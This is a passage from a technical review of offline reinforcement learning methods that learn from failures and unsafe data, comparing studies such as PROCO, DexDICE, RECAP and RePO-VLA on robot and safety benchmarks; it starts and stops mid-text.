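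The proof covers a modified version of AsymRE that adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The proof also assumes that each action leads to only one possible next state. This is true of writing text, where choosing a token adds it to the response, but not of treating patients or driving among other vehicles. Cao and colleagues note that the best policy is generally no longer a stable point of this kind of training when outcomes are random.

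When every recorded response to a question failed, imitating everything also makes the policy copy the failures weakly, as advantage-weighted copying does. If all eight responses have a reward of −1, the average is −1 and the lowered baseline is −1.1, so each failure gets a weight of +0.1.

### A target instead of an endless push

Another way to make the push stop is to give each failure a target probability. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, train a policy to minimise a squared error, written here with β as in the copying rule:

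$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}-\big(r(y)-V^*\big)\Big)^2$$

V* is a soft average of the recorded rewards that gives extra weight to the high ones. The loss lowers a failure's probability until it reaches its target, and raises it if training pushes the probability below that target.

Suppose half the recorded responses have a reward of +1 and half have −1, with β = 1. V* is then about 0.43, and the target probability for failures is e^(−1.43), or about 0.24, times their recorded share. Failures end up with 12% of the probability, the same as with advantage-weighted copying, because both methods aim for the same best policy under a closeness limit. This loss therefore reliably limits how far failures are pushed down, but it doesn't avoid them more strongly than copying does. If every recorded response to a question failed with the same reward, V* equals that reward and the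 target leaves their probability unchanged.

The brake seems to work well on old data. Ritter and colleagues trained a coding model on responses from a policy up to about 400 updates out of date. It matched or outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained with GRPO, while using about a third as many generated responses. On three maths competitions, their method also outperformed a version of GRPO that corrects for old data with probability ratios.

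### Where the freed probability goes

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied the weights of successes and failures separately. They point out that moving a baseline changes the balance between the two by different amounts on easy and hard questions, which makes experiments hard to interpret. So they multiplied the weight of all failures by one factor and measured the effect on *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options.

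Giving successes more weight made entropy collapse. Correct solutions resembled each other more than wrong ones did, so reinforcing them kept pushing the model in the same few directions. Giving failures more weight raised entropy, because pushing the model away from one token frees probability without directing it to any particular alternative.

In the basic form of training, lowering one token's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so very unlikely tokens gain little. A token at 0.3 gets 300 times the increase of one at 0.001. But most language models are trained with an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each update. Decugis and colleagues show that when failures outweigh successes, Adam raises the scores of all the tokens that the model never samples by about the same amount, even though the model has no evidence for them.

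Some pushing away from failures can be useful. Their 7-billion-parameter model did best with failures weighted two to three times as heavily as in the balanced version, because it otherwise settled on a few brittle patterns. For a 32-billion-parameter model, they used a factor of only 1.25. Too much weight on failures undid earlier training and blocked learning. They recommend starting with balanced weights and increasing the weight on failures only if entropy collapses.

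These models generated new responses throughout training, so a token that had become too likely would soon appear in a response and receive a reward or a penalty. An offline policy gets no such correction, so the same side effect is more worrying.

### Rejected actions in a robot's log

The clearest evidence from robotics comes from Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*. Their method sorts recorded actions into accepted and rejected ones, and combines three terms:

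$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi]\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi]\;-\;\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$$

The terms raise the probability of accepted actions, lower that of rejected ones, and keep the policy close to a reference policy π_ref. The number α sets the balance between accepted and rejected actions, and κ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to π_ref.

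Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the constraint from the goal of removing failures from the reference policy while keeping the other responses in the same proportions to each other. In the earlier example, the wrong response made up 50% of the record and the two correct ones 30% and 20%. If training uses only the rejected responses (α = 0), the push away from the wrong response has strength 1 and the constraint pulls back with strength 0.5κ. With κ = 2, the two cancel, and the policy gives the wrong response 0% and the correct ones 60% and 40%. With κ = 3, the wrong response keeps 25%. With κ below 2, the push is stronger than the pull, and training has no stopping point.

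In simulated control tasks where the robots kept collecting data, policies learned from rejected actions alone, but only when κ was large enough. Without the constraint, training could quickly collapse. When policies learned only from accepted actions, the value of κ made little difference.

The offline test used 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm stacking objects, guided by camera images. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a critic on all the episodes. They used it to label actions in the first 40,000, accepting those with a positive advantage and rejecting those with a negative one. The closeness term was behaviour cloning on all 140,000 episodes. The table gives the average reward over 100 test episodes:

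| Training signal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cloning all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Cloning and accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning and rejected actions | 77 |
| Cloning, accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Adding rejected actions to cloning more than tripled the reward, whereas adding accepted ones made almost no difference. The first 40,000 episodes contained few good actions, so copying them more helped little, while rejection kept the policy from copying the many bad ones.

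Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and it may be weaker in more natural settings. The comparison did not include a policy that copied only the accepted actions from all 140,000 episodes, which would have shown how well a policy could do by filtering out the bad actions. The reward measured success at stacking, so the result concerns poor performance rather than harm.

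The method also depends on the critic's labels. The earlier log contains 500 uses each of the risky and the safe action and, by chance, no damage. The recorded rewards are 2 for the risky action and 1.5 for the safe one, with an average of 1.75. The risky action therefore has an advantage of +0.25 and the safe one −0.25, so the method accepts the risky action and pushes the policy away from the safe one.

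## Must the dataset contain harm for a policy to avoid it?

In the log with 500 harmless uses of the risky action, nothing marked that action as risky, so even careful training could not reliably teach a policy to reject it. In other cases, someone may be able to describe the danger, or the log may break off wherever a supervisor stepped in. Researchers disagree about whether such clues can replace recorded harm, partly because two studies that removed the harm from similar logs reached seemingly opposite results.

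### Two studies with the harm removed

Li and colleagues tested their idea of a survival instinct on DSRL's 16 Safety-Gymnasium navigation logs. They deleted every transition with a cost above zero and trained ATAC and PSPI, two pessimistic methods with no cost critic or cost limit, on the rest. They compared these with the specialised safety method that had done best on each task in the original benchmark. The safety methods had been trained on the full logs, including the harmful transitions.

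ATAC met the cost limit on nine tasks, PSPI on six, and the specialised methods on seven. ATAC failed worst on the four circle tasks, where its cost was about three to six times the limit. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, which introduces the PROCO method, reports much worse results from logs without violations. Of the six existing methods in its main comparison, the most successful met the cost limit on three of 17 tasks. Those three policies had rewards of 0.00, −1.01 and −1.51 on a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded return, so none of them was useful. FISOR met the limit on no tasks, and its average cost was 10.7 times the limit.

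### Different limits on harm

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the limits. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which is equivalent to using a single limit of:

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{80}}\approx 34.3$$

The PROCO study allowed a cost of only 10 per run. Twelve tasks appear in both studies, so we can convert their results to the same units. In the table, the first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the others from the PROCO study:

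| Method, trained without recorded violations | Average reward | Average cost per run | Tasks with cost up to 34.3 | Tasks with cost up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 0.22 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| PSPI | 0.21 | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.22 | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.52 | 118 | 1 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.09 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Under the stricter limit, ATAC and PSPI would have failed every task. ATAC's results are close to those of a plain clone, with the same average reward and a cost about 14% lower. One study therefore reports success and the other failure partly because similar results were judged against different limits.

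The comparison is somewhat unfair to ATAC. Li and colleagues ran policies with several levels of pessimism and kept the one with the highest reward among those that met the limit. This favours policies just below the limit, and five of ATAC's nine successes had costs between 94% and 100% of it. With a limit of 10, they might have kept more cautious policies. But someone with only a log could not run the policies to choose between them, and the best pessimism setting ranged from 0.1 to 100 across tasks.

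### What the algorithms do with a gap in the data

FISOR's cost was almost three times that of a clone, and the limits do not explain why. FISOR learns which states are infeasible by passing recorded violations back to earlier states. Without any recorded violations, every state looks feasible, so its safety test rejects nothing and it copies the recorded actions that earned the most reward.

A sufficiently pessimistic method could treat missing data like a recorded penalty. Suppose that fast robots in a circle task earn 1 per step but cross a boundary after ten steps, while slow robots stay inside it and earn 0.5 per step. Filtering removes the crossings, so the data for the fast runs ends at the boundary. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving slowly forever is worth 50. A critic that assumes the fast runs continue safely values them at 100 and ranks them above the slow runs. But ATAC's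 implementation allows targets as low as −200. If the critic assigned that value to everything after the cutoff, the fast route would be worth about −171.

In principle, this also handles infeasible states. Every path from such a state leads to a violation, and therefore out of the filtered data, so a pessimistic critic should assign the state a low value even without safety labels.

Filtering leaves only safe states, as the survival theorem requires, but the theorem also requires that some safe policy can stay within the data. This second condition fails if every recorded robot that reached a certain position went on to cross the boundary, because the filtered log then contains no safe way to continue from there. Li and colleagues consider the condition a mild assumption, but they did not check it for these logs.

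The circle results could mean that this condition fails, but other explanations are possible. A position just outside the boundary looks much like one just inside it, so a network may extend its high estimates across the boundary. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory ignores how hard it is to find a good policy through training. They suggest that the circle logs are hard to learn from, since the specialised methods struggled too.

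How the data is filtered may also matter. Li and colleagues deleted single transitions, which leaves the steps leading up to each violation in the log. Infeasible states therefore probably remained, as they did in the PROCO study's logs, although only the PROCO study examined their effect. Neither study tried removing whole runs, which had worked well for Haroon and Fleming.

### Describing the harm instead of recording it

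PROCO replaces recorded violations with a written description of the hazard. It has four steps:

1. **Learn the dynamics.** PROCO trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the five most accurate.
2. **Write a cost function.** A language model reads what the robot's sensors measure and what counts as unsafe. It writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be stricter than the actual rule.
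3. **Simulate violations.** Starting from recorded states, PROCO adds noise to the policy's actions and predicts what happens one step later. It keeps the predictions that the program labels unsafe, and also uses the program to relabel the original log.
4. **Learn which states are feasible.** The violation critic trains on the relabelled log and the simulated violations. The reward critic and the policy still train only on recorded transitions.

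The second step includes a check that the program catches each of 100 recorded unsafe samples and labels between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, where being within 0.3 metres of a hazard was unsafe, the first program used that distance for hazards and labelled 2% of the safe data as unsafe. The second used 0.6 metres and labelled 40%, so the third used 0.45 metres.

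The extra margin allows PROCO to find infeasible states by simulating a single step. Suppose a robot that makes five decisions a second is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 0.6 metres away, and needs 1 metre to stop. Even with full braking, it is about 0.41 metres from the wall one step later, so a one-step simulation shows no collision. But with a margin of 0.45 metres, every available action leads to a state labelled unsafe, so the critic learns that the current state is infeasible.

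For simulated transitions, the critic uses the worst prediction among the models T̂:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\}$$

As in FISOR, h is positive in unsafe states and negative elsewhere. If only one of five models predicts a collision, its prediction determines the target.

The PROCO study also proves a lower limit on the estimate for an infeasible state:

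$$\bar Q_h(s,a)\;\ge\;h_{\min}+\gamma^t\Big(\mathbb E[h(s_t)]-h_{\min}-tK\delta\Big)$$

Here t is the number of steps to the violation, δ bounds the model's error, and K measures how strongly the expected violation depends on that error. With h = −1 for safe states, h = 25 for unsafe ones, γ = 0.99 and Kδ = 2, the estimate is at least 22.8 when a violation is certain one step ahead, so the critic detects the danger. At 15 steps, the lower bound falls to −4.4, which no longer guarantees detection.

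Longer simulations did worse in practice. With five steps instead of one, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41 times the limit. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to predict.

### What PROCO gained and lost

Adding PROCO to FISOR raised the number of tasks within the cost limit from 0 to 15 out of 17. Average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60 times the limit, but average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Seven of the 15 safe policies had rewards below 0.1, so some were safe largely because they did very little. Others remained useful, such as the policy for a four-legged walker, which had no violations and a reward of 0.52.

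PROCO also raised the number of safe tasks for two other specialised methods, from one to 12 for CAPS and from two to eight for LSPC, again with much lower rewards.

Most of the reduction in FISOR's average cost came from relabeling the log to show what was dangerous. When the researchers used the program only for this, without simulating any violations, average cost still fell to 1.27 times the limit. But only seven tasks met the limit in that version, roughly half as many as with the simulated violations.

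PROCO does use some recorded harm, because it checks the program with 100 unsafe samples. Without that check and the one on safe data, the average cost was 1.45 times the limit, and eight tasks stayed within the limit. A policy can therefore learn to avoid some harms that are missing from its log, if someone can describe them.

The PROCO study notes that its method works only if the quantity needed to recognise the hazard can be inferred from the robot's observations, and that it does not yet work with camera images. A human expert, rather than a language model, could write the program, but would also have to know about the hazard.

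### Putting some of the harm back

The PROCO paper also tests logs with 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the unsafe data restored. With 10% restored, FISOR's average cost fell from 10.70 to about 6.9 times the limit, which is still far too high. PROCO remained much safer than FISOR until all the unsafe data were restored, when adding PROCO became a trade-off between safety and reward.

With PROCO, restoring unsafe data moderately increased the average cost, from 0.60 times the limit with none to about 0.75 times at 10%, while the reward stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the policy, which learns by copying recorded actions, also copied some of the unsafe ones. They did not test this by giving the unsafe data only to the violation critic. If they are right, the same transitions can both improve the estimate of danger and make the policy more dangerous.

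### Learning from safe and fast demonstrations

Another option is to collect examples of safe behaviour. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use ten safe demonstrations, which may be slow, and ten high-performing ones, which may be unsafe. The rest of the log has no reward or cost labels. The aim is to behave like the high-performing demonstrators while using only actions that the safe ones might have taken:

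$$\min_d\;\mathrm{KL}(d\|d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_S)$$

The distributions d, d_P and d_S describe how often state-action pairs occur under the new policy, the high-performing demonstrators and the safe demonstrators. A distribution's support, written supp, is the set of pairs that occur at all. If a safe driver usually goes slowly on a straight road but sometimes goes fast, the policy is therefore allowed to go fast there every time.

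DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the whole log, and permits pairs that score above a threshold. The threshold is set so that fewer than 1% of the pairs in the safe demonstrations fall below it. A second classifier measures how closely each pair resembles the high-performing demonstrations. The method then calculates a weight for each recorded transition and trains a policy to copy the recorded actions using those weights.

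DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks. A related method, which penalised any difference from how often the safe demonstrators took each action, met it on 32 but earned lower average rewards in all three groups of tasks. DexDICE's advantage over this method is therefore higher reward at a similar level of safety.

These experiments do not show that a log can do without harm, because the unlabelled data included the unsafe runs. Seo and colleagues assume that the whole log is a mixture of safe and unsafe behaviour:

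$$d_U=\eta\,d_S+(1-\eta)\,d_N$$

In the log, η is the share of safe behaviour and d_N is the distribution of unsafe behaviour. If η is 0.8, a state-action pair that occurs only in safe behaviour is 1.25 times as common in the safe demonstrations as in the whole log, and a pair that occurs only in unsafe behaviour has a ratio of zero. If the log contained no unsafe behaviour, η would be 1 and the ratio would be 1 for every pair. DexDICE doesn't need harm labels, but it still learns from the contrast between safe demonstrations and a log that contains harm.

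Seo and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot, using data from 114 runs driven by a person. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came too close to an obstacle. A policy trained to copy the safe demonstrations reached the goal in eight trials, took more than twice as long, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. Copying safe demonstrations was not enough to keep the robot safe, although ten trials per method is a small test.

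The theorem shows that, under several conditions, the ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. The trained policy has no such guarantee because it gives every action some probability. Replacing each proposed action with a nearby permitted one reduces this problem but does not remove it, since some states may have no permitted action.

### Collecting failures on purpose

If harm is missing from the log, researchers can also cause it under controlled conditions. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure-Aware RL* to make later online learning safer. In simulation, they added noise to a partly trained policy and recorded between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions containing failures, such as pushing an object out of reach. They also collected 120 demonstrations of how to recover from near-failures.

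They used the failures to train a *world model*, which predicts what will happen over the next few steps. When the policy proposes an action a, the model estimates the risk:

$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\hat C(s_i,a_i)$$

Ĉ is the predicted failure signal, close to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the total exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy acts in place of the main policy. The main policy continues to learn online, while the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

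This reduced the number of episodes with failures by an average of 43.6% across four simulated tasks. On a real robot arm, failures during 50 training episodes fell by an average of 73.1% across three tasks. Collecting all the demonstrations for each real task took 30 to 60 minutes.

During a million simulated steps, between about 880 and 3,400 episodes per task still included a failure. Li, Lei and colleagues tested other ways to predict failure and recover, but did not train the world model without recorded failures. Their results therefore show that deliberately collected failures can be useful, but do not show that they are necessary. The approach also requires failures that are acceptable to cause, such as dropping a ball but not poisoning a patient.

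### An experiment to settle the question

A fair test would start with one set of full logs and make several versions of equal size. One version would leave out every run with a violation. Another would leave out only the violating transitions and keep the steps leading up to them. Further versions would restore 100 harmful transitions, 1% of the harmful data, or 10% of it. The researchers would train a behavior clone, ATAC, FISOR, and FISOR with PROCO on each version. They would fix all settings before running any policy, and report the actual cost per run so that readers could apply any cost limit.

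If pessimism is enough, ATAC's cost should be low without harmful transitions in the dataset, and adding them back should change it little. If knowledge of the hazard is enough, PROCO should do well without them while FISOR fails. If neither can replace recorded harm, costs should fall only when the harmful transitions are added back.

The test should also include a harm that depends on chance. Suppose a robot slips on one patch of floor in 5% of crossings, and nobody mentions the patch to the language model. Deleting the slips leaves a log full of successful crossings, so the patch looks familiar and safe. Pessimism doesn't help because there is no gap in the data at the patch, and PROCO's dynamics model has no slips to learn from. Policies trained with any of the four methods should keep crossing the patch until the slips are put back in the log.

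## Should failures train the policy or only the value estimate?

When a log contains failures, researchers have to decide which parts of the learner should train on them. Wang and colleagues argue that a robot can learn from a collision where the danger is, but not what it should have done instead. They think recorded failures should lower value estimates and never serve as examples for the policy. Researchers who favour negative gradients would train the policy on failures directly, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues did with their stacking robot. A compromise is to train the policy on failures that are labelled as bad.

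### Collisions for the critic only

Wang and colleagues trained IQL's critic on their whole log, a tenth of which came from collision runs, and its policy on the successful runs alone. For comparison, they trained IQL on everything, IQL on successes only, and a clone of the successes. Each policy attempted 50 trips in each of three simulated rooms, and they repeated the whole test three times. The log came from the first room. The table gives the percentage of trips that ended in a collision, with the reported spread in the last column:

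| Training | First room | Second room | Third room | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of successes | 5.3 | 3.3 | 30.7 | 13.1 ± 3.7 |
| IQL, successes only | 6.0 | 3.6 | 27.4 | 12.3 ± 2.7 |
| IQL, everything mixed | 7.2 | 4.8 | 32.4 | 14.8 ± 3.0 |
| IQL, collisions for the critic only | 4.7 | 2.7 | 25.3 | 10.9 ± 1.6 |

Critic-only training had the lowest collision rate in every room and mixing had the highest, but the differences are small. Over 450 trips, two equally safe policies would typically differ by about two percentage points through luck, so critic-only training's 1.4-point improvement over training on successes only could easily be chance. The 3.9-point gap between critic-only training and mixing is better evidence of a real difference, though it is not much larger than the difference expected from luck.

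Critic-only training also drew a smaller share of each batch from collision runs than mixing did. In the mixed log, about 26 of the 256 transitions in a batch would come from those runs. Wang and colleagues cut that share to 1.5%, or about four transitions, for critic-only training because they worried that more would make the robot too cautious. They did not test the two changes separately, so the smaller share could explain some or all of the improvement.

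The policies were also run on a real wheeled robot and a real four-legged one. Only the critic-only policy got the four-legged robot past the obstacles to its goal without a collision. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't give collision rates.

Collisions can influence a policy that never copies them because they change the weights of the actions it does copy. Suppose some successful runs passed a shelf at 10 centimetres and others at 50, while several collision runs also came within 10 centimetres. A critic trained only on the successes may value the tighter, shorter route more highly. Adding the collisions to its training data lowers its estimate for that route. If the advantages become −0.5 for the tight route and +0.5 for the wide one, weighted copying with β = 1 gives the wide route 73% of the weight.

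This also limits the critic to shifting weight between actions that successful runs contain. If no successful run got out of a tight corner, the policy has no example of how to do so, however low the critic rates the corner.

### Why adding failures can hurt

Advantage-weighted copying gives every recorded action a positive weight, so a policy trained with collision runs in the data copies them to some extent. It copies them less when the critic clearly separates good actions from bad ones, but a single action often makes little difference to the outcome. The robot moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and receives five commands a second, so one command moves it at most 10 centimetres. Most commands in a collision run therefore probably have an advantage near zero. With β = 1, a command with an advantage of −0.1 keeps 90% of its normal weight.

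Collision runs could also make up much more than a tenth of the data near obstacles, where successful runs seldom go. If half the commands recorded there came from collision runs, and each of those commands kept 90% of its weight, collision runs would still supply 47% of what the policy copies near obstacles.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a two-armed robot. A policy trained only on successful demonstrations folded a towel in four of ten trials. The researchers then added runs in which the robot made a mistake and a person steered it back on course. After training on these complete runs, the policy failed all ten trials. When they cut out the mistakes and kept only the corrections, it again succeeded in four. They suggest that a policy trained on the complete runs learns the mistake as a step leading to the correction.

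### Telling the policy which actions were bad

*Advantage conditioning* keeps the failures in the policy's training data but gives the policy an extra input that labels each action as good or bad. The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action. When it runs, the input is always set to "good".

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used this approach at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It has three steps:

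1. **Collect runs.** The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. They may also take over to correct mistakes.
2. **Train a value function.** It predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail.
3. **Label and imitate.** An action gets a "positive" label if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and a "negative" one otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The model then learns to reproduce every action, given its label.

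The advantage compares the value before and after a stretch of N steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i+V(s_{t+N})-V(s_t)$$

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, so V = −400. If it predicts 350 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 350 + 400 = 0, and the robot is on schedule. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 500, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 400 = −150.

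The value function learns from how each recorded attempt ended instead of from Bellman updates, so its targets don't depend on guesses about unseen actions. The drawback is that it estimates how well past policies would finish the task, not how well the new policy would.

In its general form, the resulting policy is:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s,\text{good})}{\mu(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

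Here μ(a|s) is the policy that generated the data, and μ(a|s, good) is that policy restricted to actions labeled good. With w = 1, the formula reduces to μ(a|s, good). In the earlier example with equal numbers of failures and successes, weighted copying gave failures 12% of the probability, whereas advantage conditioning gives them none if the labels are correct.

A larger w matters when the labels are noisy. Suppose two actions are equally common, and one gets the good label 80% of the time and the other 40%. The policy chooses the better action 67% of the time with w = 1 and 80% of the time with w = 2. Amin and colleagues mostly used w = 1, because high values can push actions to the edge of the range in the data and make the robot move aggressively.

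With w = 1 and perfect learning, the result is the same as deleting every action labelled bad and cloning the rest. Any advantage over this filter must therefore come from what the network learns by modelling the bad actions, such as how cloth moves or what a dropped object looks like. A large model learning from camera images could plausibly benefit in this way, but Amin and colleagues did not test their method against the filter.

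Conditioning on a "good" label also requires good examples in the data. If every recorded action in some state was bad, the model has to extrapolate to produce a good one, much as an ordinary critic does with unseen actions. The labels can also repeat the critic's mistakes, so a risky action that happened to cause no harm in the log could be labeled good.

### The shirt-folding tests

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted copying and a version of PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, training all three on the same robot data. RECAP folded by far the most items per hour. Weighted copying had a reasonable success rate but produced a much slower policy. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update and did not perform well. Weighted copying and PPO both struggled to improve on a model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone.

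The comparison is not perfectly matched, because weighted copying started from a model whose earlier training had not used advantage labels. It also measured speed and success at folding, not harm.

A second test targeted a specific failure. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. Amin and colleagues ran two rounds of RECAP, each with 600 new attempts and no human corrections, and the final policy succeeded 97% of the time.

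This is strong evidence that the method can remove a known failure, but it isn't a purely offline result. In each round, the latest policy acted on the real robot, so the next dataset included its mistakes and their consequences. Amin and colleagues describe this as iterated offline training. If the first round had taught the robot a new mistake, the second could have corrected it, which isn't possible when a policy is trained on one fixed dataset, such as a hospital's records.

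### Labels on a fixed dataset

Liufu and colleagues tested the offline part of RECAP by itself. They also tested their own method, RePO-VLA, which gives the policy a number between 0 and 1 instead of a good or bad label. Successful and corrective actions get 1, and mistakes that precede a correction get 0. When the policy runs, it always receives 1.

The tests used two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with and without someone disturbing the robot partway through. The person running the trials did not know which policy was in control. The table gives average success rates:

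| Policy | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 35% | 20% |
| Offline RECAP, 50 extra runs | 55% | 30% |
| Offline RECAP, 100 extra runs | 75% | 60% |
| RePO-VLA, 100 extra runs | 70% | 65% |

Offline RECAP clearly improved on the original policy, so advantage conditioning can work without repeated rounds of data collection. The table does not show whether RECAP or RePO-VLA is better, because each average covers only 20 trials and a single trial shifts it by five points. RECAP also learned from the original policy's normal runs, while RePO-VLA learned from runs in which people deliberately caused mistakes and then corrected them. Liufu and colleagues had to use a public reimplementation of RECAP because the official code was not available. They conclude that neither method dominates.

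Another of their tests isolates the effect of the labels. On the towel task, they trained two policies on the same enlarged dataset, with the same starting model and training budget. Across both conditions, the policy trained without value labels succeeded in four of 20 trials, and the policy trained with them succeeded in 14. This difference is large even for so few trials, and it suggests that a policy trained on failures needs a signal of which actions were bad. It does not show that such a policy beats critic-only training.

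The labels also needed enough data to be useful. With 50 correction runs per task, RePO-VLA succeeded in 30% of disturbed trials across four tasks, while a policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 37.5%. With four times as many correction runs, RePO-VLA reached 75% on the two tasks tested, but the comparison policy was not given the extra data.

### Sound steps in failed runs

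Both approaches must account for the possibility that most steps in a failed run are good. A robot can drive well for 95 steps and make its mistake in the last five. If training labels all 100 steps as failures, 95 of the labels are wrong.

Training the policy away from every action in a failed run does less damage when successes are common. Suppose an ordinary, sound action appears equally often in successful and failed runs, and training pushes towards it with a weight of 1 in successes and away from it with a weight of 1 in failures. The net weight is +0.8 if 90% of runs succeed, but −0.4 if only 30% do, in which case the policy learns to avoid the action.

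RECAP reduces this problem by evaluating each action over the next N steps rather than by the final outcome. Good steps long before the shirt falls keep an advantage near zero, but good steps within N steps of the fall are still penalized.

RePO-VLA uses a simpler rule for runs that end in failure. The label of step t in a run of T steps is:

$$v_t=V(\tau)\,\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^{3}$$

V(τ) measures how closely the failed run resembled successful ones. Halfway through the run, a step's label is one eighth of V(τ), and 90% of the way through it is one thousandth. This labeling works if the mistake that causes the failure comes late, but a mistake in the first few steps that makes failure unavoidable would get one of the highest labels in the run.

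*Failure-guided retrieval* avoids labelling failed actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes FERT, a method that trains the policy to copy only successful runs and uses failures to choose which parts of those runs to emphasise. FERT takes about three seconds of a failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. It then finds the ten most similar stretches in successful runs and samples them more often during training.

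On a phone-packing task with 16 robots, this policy succeeded in 104 of 120 trials. A policy trained without the retrieval step, on evenly sampled successful runs, succeeded in 77, worse than before training began. Failures can therefore be very useful without lowering a value estimate or appearing in the policy update. But the robots kept collecting data throughout, and the method depends on having a successful run that passed through a similar situation.

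### Inferring the cost of each step

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, work with even less information. They have a small set of runs that someone has marked as unsafe and a large set of unmarked runs, some safe and some not. Neither set contains rewards or costs. Their method learns a cost ĉ between 0 and 1 for each step, such that an unsafe run τ_N tends to have a higher total than an unmarked run τ_U:

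$$P(\tau_N\succ\tau_U)=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}},\qquad C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

Training raises this probability. Suppose an unsafe run has eight ordinary steps and two speeding steps, while an unmarked run has ten ordinary steps. If every step has the same cost, the totals are equal and the probability is 50%. If speeding costs 1 and ordinary driving costs 0, the totals are 2 and 0, ignoring the discount, and the probability is 88%. Raising the cost of ordinary steps doesn't help, because they occur in both runs. Training therefore assigns higher costs to whatever is more common in the unsafe runs.

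If all the runs marked unsafe came from one building, the method could penalize that building's corridors, even though the corridors may not be what made the runs unsafe.

A cost critic adds up the cost model's predictions over future steps. The policy learns to copy the unmarked runs while favouring actions with lower predicted cost. OSIL is close to critic-only training because the marked runs train only the cost model. However, the policy also copies any unsafe runs in the unmarked set.

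On six DSRL tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a method trained with the true rewards and costs. One competing method learned from the same comparisons between runs but used the result only to weight the actions it copied. It was safer than plain cloning but less safe than OSIL, perhaps because each weight reflects a single step, while a critic's estimate also includes what follows. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of marked runs from 50 to 5 on one navigation task, OSIL's results gradually got worse but were still better than its competitors'.

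### Finding the decisions that mattered

Another approach is to look for the decisions where successful and unsuccessful runs diverged. Islam (2026) studied this in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, using data from hospitals and a tutoring program.

HALIDE, an earlier method in the dissertation, weights each whole run by its outcome, which in the tutoring data is how much the student learned. Each policy had to predict the choices of students in later semesters and received an accuracy score (F1) from 0 to 1. A policy trained on the 94 most successful students scored 0.742. Adding the other students without weights lowered the score to 0.716, while adding them with weights raised it to 0.782. These differences are uncertain because scores varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between semesters. With a simpler learning method, adding the other students without weights improved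 the score.

Islam's later method, CCHAL, weights each decision instead. It first groups runs by outcome and by how serious the case was at the start. For each decision, it finds similar situations and compares what the successful and unsuccessful groups did. If 70% of both groups gave a treatment, the decision does not distinguish the groups and its score is zero. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other gave it, the score is about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

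Comparing patients who were equally ill on arrival makes it easier to tell harmful treatments from treatments given to the sickest patients. Some confusion remains, because these patients can deteriorate at different rates before the treatment decision.

CCHAL uses failed runs to learn a reward function but not to train the model that imitates decisions. Islam reports that CCHAL outperformed HALIDE on three sets of hospital records and the tutoring data. CCHAL changes several things at once, so this result is evidence for judging individual decisions rather than for keeping failures out of imitation.

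### When each approach has better support

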